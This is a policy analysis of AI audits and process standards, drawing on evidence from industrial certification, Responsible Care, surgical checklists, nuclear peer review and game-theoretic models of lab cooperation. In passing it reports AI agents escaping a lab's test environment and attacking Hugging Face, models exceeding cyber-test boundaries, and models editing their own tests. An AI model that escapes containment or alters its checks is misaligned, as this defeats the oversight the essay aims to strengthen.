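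**Security.** An evaluator may need a model with its safeguards lowered, which is dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had exceeded the intended boundaries in cyber tests run by two outside partners. Auditors need better-isolated test environments, and perhaps should do the riskiest tests only at the lab. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's own environment, so excluding outside evaluators wouldn't solve the problem.

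At METR's top advertised salary, Apollo's 24 person-months would cost about $1 million, close to the estimate for a level 2 audit. A company with the money to train a frontier model can afford that. Smaller developers would find it harder, which is one argument for having several levels of audit. California also has to let companies reuse suitable parts of earlier audits, including those for ISO/IEC 42001. A careful lab could still reasonably object to paying for audits if its competitors didn't. A law requiring all of them to be audited would address that objection better than a discount.

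The objection that audit criteria are immature is the hardest to answer. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI control nonprofit, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body set up by leading developers, found that the lack of technical standards leads evaluators to design their studies inconsistently. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the White House accord of September 2026 didn't settle what auditors should test. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws partly because national and international standards were still developing.

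Brundage and colleagues propose keeping an audit's goals stable while its methods change with the models. Auditors would also write down their tests and success criteria before seeing any results. OpenAI published advice on designing valid evaluations in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), but a method that a developer recommends for testing its own models also needs outside scrutiny.

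Auditors can already check, without better tests, whether a lab ran the tests it promised, reported the bad results along with the good ones, and got the right person's approval before a release. For example, an auditor could have found Anthropic's late tests in 2024 without knowing how dangerous the model was. Judging whether a model is safe is much harder, and an audit report should make clear whether the auditor judged the model's safety or only checked the lab's procedures.

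People also disagree about whether the law should require audits while the methods are this uncertain. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the registration law, thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an audit exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for auditors to get deeper changes. Both effects are plausible, but a voluntary system gives the least information about the companies that most need an audit, because they can decline one.

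## What process standards achieved in other industries

An audit can show that a company follows its procedures, but not that those procedures make anyone safer. Companies have held accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates only since 2024, so nobody can yet say whether that standard reduces harm. Researchers have had decades to study older standards, and have compared injuries, accidents and toxic waste at thousands of factories with and without certificates. Some of the standards helped, but at least one programme seems to have made pollution slightly worse.

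### Selection and effect

Suppose factories with a safety certificate have 30 injuries a year per 1,000 workers, and factories without one have 40. The difference may be a selection effect, in which safer factories are more likely to apply because they have less to fix before the audit. The work of getting certified may also have prevented injuries, as the standard's supporters hope, and both effects can occur at once.

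A carmaker choosing a supplier can use the certificate as a sign of a safe factory even if the standard did not make the factory safer. But a government considering whether to make the standard compulsory needs to know whether it prevents injuries, because the law would also apply to factories that would never have volunteered.

Selection can also work the other way. A factory with a bad record may want a certificate to reassure its customers. If enough such factories apply, a standard that prevents injuries could look useless or even harmful.

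Deciding at random who gets certified would be the cleanest solution, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random. But companies choose for themselves whether to adopt a standard, so researchers usually compare each certified factory with an uncertified one in the same industry, of similar size and with a similar injury record.

They often combine this with difference-in-differences. Imagine that a factory had 50 injuries a year before certification and 36 afterwards, while its match went from 50 to 45 over the same period. Five of the 14 injuries avoided would probably have disappeared anyway, perhaps because newer machines were safer. The estimated effect of certification is therefore nine fewer injuries a year, or 20 percent of the 45 the factory would otherwise have had.

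Researchers using this method can still mistakenly credit the standard with improvements that had another cause. For example, the factory might have hired a new manager who applied for the certificate and also replaced the most dangerous machines.

### Quality management and injuries

ISO 9001 is a quality standard, so any effect on injuries is a side effect. Such an effect is plausible because a company that writes down how its staff do a job may notice that a step is dangerous.

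In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel tested this on a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted ISO 9001, but the total cost of injuries did not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business than the comparison group. Among the companies that survived, adopters increased their sales, staff and average pay faster. This fits Cihon's view of ISO 9001 as a network standard that companies adopt mainly for their own benefit.

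*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) uses country-level data from 92 countries between 1993 and 2012. A 1 percent increase in a country's ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04 percent lower rate of workplace injuries. By that estimate, doubling a country's certificates would go with an injury rate about 3 percent lower. The link was stronger in countries with weak laws on workers' rights, and the study interprets this as a sign that voluntary standards can fill gaps left by governments.

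National figures can't show whether injuries fell in the certified companies. As a country gets richer, more of its companies may get certified while its workers move from farms and building sites into offices, where they are less likely to get hurt. The Californian study is better evidence because it follows individual companies, and it found only a small improvement.

### A safety standard in America and Spain

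OHSAS 18001, which came into use in 1999, set requirements for a health and safety management system to prevent injuries. ISO 45001, which is based on it, has since become the third most popular management system standard in the world.

The best evidence on whether workplaces certified to a safety management standard are safer comes from Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* They combined confidential records from large certification bodies with US government injury data for individual workplaces from 1995 to 2016. They matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about as likely to seek certification, and compared how their injury records changed.

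The study found that workplaces that went on to get certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After certification, the total number of cases was 20 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work were 24 percent lower.

Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's committee on health and safety, discussed an earlier draft of the study in LRQA's *The Future in Focus* (2022). In that draft, each additional injury or illness lowered a workplace's odds of adopting the standard within two years by 21 percent, and each case that caused lost working time lowered them by 36 percent. The results for the most severe injuries were too imprecise for a firm conclusion. Cottam pointed out that the study doesn't show what changed in how people worked.

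The main comparison used only about 300 certified workplaces, although ten certification bodies supplied details of just over 1,300 certifications, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. BSI and LRQA both sell certification, and "proven" in BSI's title is too strong. Still, the injury data came from a survey that the law requires employers to answer, so the result doesn't depend on what certified companies say about the benefits of their certificates.

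A Spanish study is much less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey of 5,147 organisations, of which 1,898 were certified. Interviewers asked managers about accidents in the previous two years and checked answers against other records where they could.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
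|---|---|---|
| Minor, with time off work | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certified companies had the higher rate. This difference is also the least reliable of the three. The figures are averages of each company's own rate, so one death in a certified company with ten employees would add about 0.05 to the certified average, as much as the entire average for the uncertified group. Most of the gap came from mining and manufacturing.

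The comparison is more favorable to certification within some industries. Certified construction companies had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 at uncertified companies. But the certified companies were larger, and large companies tend to have fewer minor accidents per employee. Certification, industry and size together explained less than 5 percent of the variation in minor accidents, and certification contributed very little of that.

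Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also found that certificates were most common in dangerous industries. About 45 percent of the construction companies were certified, compared with 29 percent of the organisations in public administration and education. They suspect that many companies in risky industries adopt the standard to look responsible, and do the paperwork without changing much else.

The Spanish result and the American finding that safer workplaces get certified may both hold, because the American finding comes from comparing similar workplaces, while the Spanish result mostly reflects differences between industries. Builders may be more likely than schools to get certified, and among builders, the careful ones may be more likely to.

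The American study is also better evidence of whether the standard works, because the Spanish survey covered only one point in time and can't show whether a company's accidents fell after it was certified. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) followed 211 listed US manufacturers over time and found that safety improved after certification. The gains were larger in companies with complex and tightly linked operations, where one failure can quickly cause another. An effect of around 20 percent on ordinary injuries is a reasonable estimate for American workplaces that chose to adopt the standard, but it may be smaller for companies that a customer or a law forces to adopt it.

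### Environmental certificates and what companies do with them

The thousands of ISO 14001 certificates described earlier show that companies wanted certification, and some evidence suggests that it also reduced pollution. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 facilities that US law treats as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's past emissions, compliance record and reasons for seeking certification.

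The "sword" in the title is the power to monitor members and punish them. ISO 14001 has a weak sword, since an auditor can take away a certificate but can't fine anybody. Potoski and Prakash concluded that even a weak sword could discourage companies from joining and then doing nothing. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a companion paper on about 3,700 facilities, they found that joining also improved compliance with government regulations.

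Other researchers have not always found a benefit. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied American makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging the standard might be a good way to reduce toxic releases from large firms. An earlier version of the paper listed four studies that had found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance, and suggested that some heavy polluters may get certified to reduce public pressure and attract fewer inspections.

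Part of the disagreement may come from treating all certified facilities alike. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Aravind and Christmann, which found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 performed no better as a whole than uncertified ones. Only those that had implemented the standard well performed better.

An average can hide the difference between facilities that take a standard seriously and those that don't. If a third of certified facilities cut their emissions by 15 percent and the rest do nothing, the average cut is only 5 percent, which researchers could miss in a study of a few hundred facilities. The facilities that took the standard seriously may also have had managers who already cared about pollution, so Aravind and Christmann's result doesn't prove that the standard caused the cuts. It does show that outsiders could learn very little from the certificate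 alone, because both kinds of facility had one.

### The chemical industry's code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

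The parallel with AI is close. A few companies had damaged the industry's reputation, so it wrote a process standard for itself. The codes required companies to keep reducing their pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report that its chief executive had to sign but no outsider had to check.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association could in theory expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was competition law, which limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

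Supporters thought the programme could work anyway, because chief executives would be embarrassed if their peers saw them fall behind, companies would share good ideas at workshops, and new employees would learn the new values from the start. Cihon similarly argues that standards could create a culture of responsibility in AI.

King and Lenox tested this with government data on toxic releases from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their competitors were more likely to be members. Large and well-known companies were too, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

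Members also reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's summary of the results in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought neither result was conclusive, because few companies had joined or left during the study and the production data were poor. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

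Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore tried another way to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of firm that joins, using 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. For each plant, they used the pressure on the firm's other plants to clean up. For example, if regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but this pressure doesn't directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits.

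On average, membership did not reduce pollution. In several models, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. The average plant was cutting this pollution by 6 percent a year, so the increase from joining offset more than a year of reductions.

The method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread from New Jersey to Louisiana. If it did spread, Responsible Care would look better than it was, so the spread can't explain the poor result.

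King and Lenox suggested that membership might make a company less careful because outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when both belong to the same programme. A heavy polluter that joins gets some protection from campaigners, and after an accident it can argue that it was following accepted practice.

The programme seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how an accident at one chemical company hurt the others, for example by lowering their share prices. This damage grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had a body to regulate itself. People had apparently become less inclined to judge the other companies by one company's accident, even though members were not cutting their pollution any faster. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that AI standards will build trust,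 because the trust didn't depend on better behaviour.

The results for accidents were more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that joining reduced members' accidents. The same companies, under the same weak rules, seem to have improved their safety but not their pollution. Self-interest may explain the difference, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and can kill its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people who live downwind.

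The industry also changed the programme. A representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification. In 2005, third-party certification became compulsory for members.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found no statistically significant effect from the change. Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared accidents at members' and non-members' facilities before and after it, using data on 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010.

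Certification may still have helped. Serious accidents are rare, so even a large study may contain too few of them to show a moderate improvement. If 500 facilities have five serious accidents in a year, a 20 percent reduction means one fewer accident, and the total could easily change by that much by chance. Members may also have made the easiest improvements before 2005. But the result is a reason not to assume that an outside audit will fix a weak programme.

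### One surgical checklist with two results

Surgeons have tested something closer to Cihon's checklist for AI researchers. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, someone confirms the patient's identity, and later a nurse confirms that no sponge is missing.

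*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11 to 7 percent.

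Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

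The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a slight rise, but not with a halving like the one in the eight hospitals. Ontario's patients were already less likely to die, which left less room for improvement, and three months may be too short for a team to change its habits. The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement.

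The way the hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered as well. In the eight-hospital study, local teams trained the staff, and researchers watched whether staff carried out six basic safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 percent. Ontario's hospitals reported that they used the checklist in nearly every operation, but nobody independently checked what happened in the operating room. In an editorial on the Ontario study, the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the checklist probably failed there because many teams weren't really using it.

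A later study in South Carolina supports this explanation. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) followed 14 hospitals that completed a programme to adapt the checklist and train their teams. Their death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38 percent in 2010 to 2.84 percent in 2013, while the rate at 44 other hospitals went from 3.50 to 3.71 percent. The 14 hospitals chose to complete the programme, so they may have been unusually keen to improve, but their death rates had followed the same trend as the other hospitals' before the programme began.

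### Why some standards worked better than others

The most consistent finding is that a process standard helps when people use it in their daily work. This fits the results from ISO 14001 facilities that implemented the standard well and from hospitals that trained their surgical teams. It also helps explain why counting certificates or ticked boxes is a poor measure of success.

The evidence for outside checks is favourable but less consistent. Responsible Care let companies assess themselves, and its members didn't pollute less, while ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 use outside auditors and have produced better results in several studies. But Responsible Care's members already had fewer accidents before certification became compulsory, and requiring it brought no measurable improvement. An audit probably helps most when the auditor watches people work and has no reason to please the company,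 as in Gujarat.

The threat of losing a certificate may be a strong enough sanction when customers care about the certificate. Responsible Care's threat of expulsion was not credible, because the association had never carried it out. But none of these studies isolated the effect of sanctions. ISO 14001 and Responsible Care also differ in their requirements, members and auditing, so researchers can't say how much of the difference in results is due to sanctions.

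Sanctions and outside checks matter most where a company would save money by being careless. Chemical companies needed less pressure to prevent explosions, which they had their own reasons to avoid, than to reduce pollution that mostly harmed other people. Nuclear operators, who have a strong shared interest in preventing one another's accidents, went further and built a system of peer review.

### What carries over to AI

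AI developers should probably expect similar results for their ordinary failures. A company has its own reasons to stop a chatbot from giving customers false information about refunds, and a management system may help it do so. An improvement of around 20 percent would be worthwhile. The company has weaker reasons to spend money preventing a danger that would mostly fall on strangers, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon. Responsible Care's record on pollution is most relevant to dangers of this kind, and self-assessment deserves the least confidence there.

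The findings on real use also apply to the research checklist. A lab that wants to know whether its checklist works should look at what its researchers did, instead of counting completed forms as Ontario mistakenly did. For example, it could check whether the model was able to edit its own tests.

It is harder to know which kinds of AI companies get certified. Safer American workplaces were more likely to get certified, but dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. A careful AI company may find ISO/IEC 42001 easy to meet, while a company with a bad reputation may have more to gain from the certificate. Until someone measures which is more common, a customer has no good reason to assume that certified AI companies were safer to begin with.

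**Rare disasters.** Researchers could measure the effect of OHSAS 18001 because injuries are common. If 300 workplaces each have ten injuries a year, a 20 percent reduction lowers the total from 3,000 to 2,400, while chance alone would rarely change it by much more than 100.

Researchers can't study the gravest AI harms this way. Suppose each of 12 frontier developers has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them causes one over ten years is 89 percent. A standard that halved each developer's risk would raise that to 94 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe is the most likely outcome either way, so it wouldn't show whether the standard had worked.

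Researchers could count smaller failures instead, such as skipped tests or models that escape from their test environments. These counts are useful only if the smaller failures have the same causes as the disasters. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had treated declining injury rates as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of major accidents. But the number of injuries from slips and falls is a poor indicator of whether a tank is about to overflow. Similarly, a lab could greatly reduce its chatbot's factual errors without learning anything about whether its most capable model would sabotage the people who rely on it.

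**Changing methods.** Viswanathan and colleagues used 22 years of injury data, and ISO 45001 had replaced the standard they were studying by the time they published. This mattered little because the two standards are similar and factory hazards change slowly. An AI study that took even five years would describe a standard's effect on models that nobody uses any more. Its findings about management, such as whether a named person can stop a release in practice, would stay relevant longer than its findings about particular tests.

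There are also very few frontier developers to compare. Most of the large American ones already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it would be nearly impossible to match each of them with a similar company that doesn't. But their certificates cover only some of their work. If a company let researchers see its incident records, they could compare the products inside its certificate's scope with those outside it, before and after certification.

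A lab could also run its own experiment by giving a new research checklist to half of its teams, chosen at random. Someone who doesn't know which teams have the checklist would then inspect a sample of training runs for known faults. This would show whether the checklist gets researchers to fix the problems it covers, which Ontario's hospitals never found out about theirs. With a few hundred runs, the lab might have an answer within months, though the experiment would not show whether the checklist prevents catastrophes.

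## How a shared standard can build trust between rival labs

A lab that ran this experiment would learn whether its checklist works, but its rivals would have only the lab's word for the result. They have reason to care, because a lab that spends six weeks testing a model may lose customers, researchers and investors to a competitor that skips the tests.

In this section, trust means the probability, q, that a lab assigns to its rival following the shared standard. If q is 0.9, the lab thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the rival runs the tests it has promised. A lab can trust a rival in this sense without liking it or sharing its goals.

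### When enough trust makes careful work worthwhile

In a simple example, two labs each decide whether to follow a testing standard or cut corners, without seeing the other's choice. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one lab, counting its profits, its reputation and the chance of a disaster. The other lab's scores are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Rival follows the standard | Rival cuts corners |
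|---|---|---|
| **Lab follows the standard** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab cuts corners** | 3 | 2 |

A lab that follows the standard alone scores 0, because it pays for the tests, falls behind its rival and still faces the risk from the rival's model. If the rival follows the standard with probability q, the lab's expected score is 4q from following the standard and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from cutting corners. Following the standard is therefore the better choice when 4q is greater than 2 + q, which means q is greater than 2/3.

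With q at 0.5, the lab expects 2 from following the standard and 2.5 from cutting corners, so it cuts corners. If the rival reasons the same way, both labs score 2 when they could have scored 4, and each finds that its suspicion was correct. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each run off after a hare. Labs seem to reason this way, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks contain provisions that depend on what rivals do.

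*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that help AI companies cooperate. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. Each factor has a counterpart in the stag hunt, and changing any one of the four scores by one point can lower the trust a lab needs to cooperate from 2/3 to 1/2.

| Factor | Change in the game | Possible cause |
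|---|---|---|
| High trust | q rises | An auditor confirms that the rival ran its tests |
| Shared upside | Both following pays 5, not 4 | Customers buy more AI once they think it is safe |
| Low exposure | Following alone pays 1, not 0 | The tests take three days, not six weeks |
| Low advantage | Cutting corners alone pays 2, not 3 | Customers are slow to switch to the first product |
| Shared downside | Both cutting corners pays 1, not 2 | An accident would bring strict rules for everybody |

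A standard can therefore encourage cooperation without increasing trust, for example by making the tests cheaper. Correcting labs' overestimates of the value of being first can help too. Askell and colleagues point out that being first is sometimes worth little, because later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its errors. If labs overrate being first, so that being the only one to cut corners looks worth 4, even 99 percent trust is not quite enough to make them follow the standard.

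### When cutting corners pays whatever the rival does

With different scores, trust makes no difference at all.

| | Rival follows the standard | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab follows the standard** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab cuts corners** | 4 | 1 |

Following the standard now brings 3q on average, and cutting corners brings 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q. Cutting corners is always one point better, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a lab that was certain its rival was complying would do better by cheating.

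To get out of this situation, the labs need a penalty for cheating. If the penalty is F and the chance of detection is p, a lab that cuts corners loses pF points on average. Compliance is therefore worthwhile once pF is at least 1, the number of points a lab gains by cheating. If an auditor catches one cheat in four, the penalty has to be at least 4 points, but if the auditor catches half of them, 2 points is enough. Audits are still useful here, but only because they make punishment more likely.

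The penalty might be a lost contract, a higher insurance premium or a fine, but a fine has to be large to deter a lab. If skipping a test is worth $20 million to a lab, California's maximum of $1 million per violation won't be enough, even if the state catches every violation.

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues studied a more complex race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). In their model, developers choose whether to sign an agreement to act safely, and signatories that break it face sanctions. These agreements worked well in all the short races they considered. Punishing all developers that took risks, including those that hadn't signed, sometimes suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited society.

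It is hard to tell which game the AI labs are playing, and it probably depends on the practice. Preventing an embarrassing chatbot failure looks like a stag hunt, since every lab suffers when the public loses confidence in AI. Delaying a model that could automate AI research looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because the lab that goes ahead could gain a lasting lead.

### How much an audit should change a rival's mind

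A promise alone should not raise q by much. In the stag hunt, a lab that secretly plans to cut corners scores 3 if its rival follows the standard and 2 if the rival doesn't, so it gains by convincing the rival that it will comply. It would therefore make the same promise as an honest lab. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990.

An audit is better evidence if careless labs pass less often than careful ones. Suppose q starts at 0.5, and that 90 percent of compliant labs and 30 percent of non-compliant labs pass the audit. Out of 100 labs of each kind, 90 compliant and 30 non-compliant ones would pass. A lab that passes therefore has a 90 in 120 chance of being compliant, so q rises to 0.75. This is Bayes' rule:

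q after a pass = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

That is above 2/3, so in the stag hunt the rival should now follow the standard too. If only 5 percent of non-compliant labs could pass, q would rise to about 0.95. If more than 45 percent could pass, q would stay below 2/3 and the rival should keep cutting corners. Gujarat's old audit system was much worse than that. At least 88 percent of the plants that broke the particulate limit got a report saying they met it, so a pass would have moved q only from 0.5 to about 0.53.

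Labs that strongly distrust each other need a stricter audit. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival complies with the standard, and that compliant labs pass the audit 90 percent of the time. If the audit also passes 30 percent of non-compliant labs, seeing the rival pass raises that chance to only 43 percent. If a stricter audit passes only 5 percent of them, the chance rises to 82 percent.

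Who sees the result also matters. Suppose lab A learns in confidence that lab B has passed. A may still think that B distrusts A and will therefore cut corners, in which case A should too. If both labs publish their results, each knows what the other has seen, and this worry gets weaker.

### What the games leave out

Labs make these decisions many times, which gives them another way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both follow the standard until one cheats, and then both abandon it. The cheater gains one point in that round but loses two in every later round. If there is always at least a one in three chance of another round, a lab does at least as well by complying. Information about cheating can then help even without a fine, provided the rival gets it in time to respond.

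This fails if the labs expect a final prize so large that later rounds won't matter. Askell and colleagues considered such a finish line speculative and thought AI companies might instead be in an endless race to stay ahead.

There are also more than two labs. If a lab has five rivals, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 59 percent. A lab that needed all five to comply would have too little trust to follow the standard, even though it trusted each rival a great deal.

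The scores reflect only the labs' preferences, so two labs could both score 4 by following a standard that is too weak to protect anyone else.

### What rivals should learn about one another

More information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

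Every team minds losing to the same degree, which the model calls enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two teams and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 23% |

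To see why knowledge raises the risk, suppose enmity is 1 and both teams know that one is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by choosing anything below 0.4. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.1, which leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster. A team with a lead of 1 or more could be completely safe without being overtaken.

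This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a similar model of competing states. A team that is 0.2 ahead might have a 55 percent chance of winning when luck matters a lot, and a 98 percent chance when it matters little. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are close to decisive, because rivals that discover they are far apart compete less. To illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's capabilities, they quote Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

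*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models states, finds that a moderately hostile competitor that is behind won't use a risky technology until it catches up. News that it had caught up would then be a warning that it might use the technology.

A process standard can help a lab learn whether a rival runs its safety tests, without revealing how capable the rival's models are. If the standard required 12 tests, for example, an auditor could confirm that the rival ran them all and dealt with every failure, without publishing the scores.

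Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) makes a similar distinction. It treats openness about safety measures and goals as plausibly good, but warns that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the race. Cihon goes further and, borrowing a phrase from Bostrom, calls the partial openness that standards allow "unambiguously good". He adds that a standard could specify how much labs should disclose, and how.

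In practice, it is hard for a lab to share information about its safety measures without also revealing its progress. If a standard requires special security only for models that can automate research, rivals who learn that a lab has started building that security can infer roughly how close it is to having such a model.

### How nuclear operators check one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other American operators realised that one careless company could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. That December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to write standards for running plants and check whether its members met them.

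About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced people from other companies' plants. They spend about two weeks watching the staff work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO's president showed the grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, naming each plant. Executives with bad grades had to watch this alongside the people whose businesses their plants were putting at risk.

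This gives operators good grounds for estimating q, because the inspectors know from their own jobs what careful work looks like. The operators' shared insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. But INPO can't close a plant. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government regulator shut the plant down after learning that staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and its top executives soon left.

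In the early 1980s a typical American plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2010 most had none, according to testimony that year from James Ellis, then the head of INPO. Some of the credit belongs to the regulator, which also became stricter after the accident, and there were no plants outside INPO to compare against. INPO and the regulator also both failed to notice acid eating into the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had gone through almost the full thickness of the lid.

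Nuclear operators were in an unusually good position to cooperate. Most sold electricity in their own regions, so a company in Ohio lost no customers when one in Georgia saved money on maintenance. Each also stood to lose a lot from another's accident. AI labs may suffer from one another's accidents too, but they compete for the same customers and researchers, so they are unlikely to let a rival's engineers watch them work for two weeks.

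A neutral evaluator could take the engineers' place. METR has already examined Anthropic's internal data and is assessing part of OpenAI's training. If it checked both labs against the same standard, each lab could learn whether the other complied without seeing the other's research. INPO also keeps its reports from the public, which helps staff speak frankly but gives outsiders little reason to share the operators' confidence.

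### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders described a problem very like the stag hunt. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they increasingly made important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In September the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to demonstrate that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

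Eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure this. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

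Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear as a model's loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, labs would agree not to go past a certain loss until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading its chain of thought. This rule about when to stop is a process standard, even though it refers to loss, which is a property of the model.

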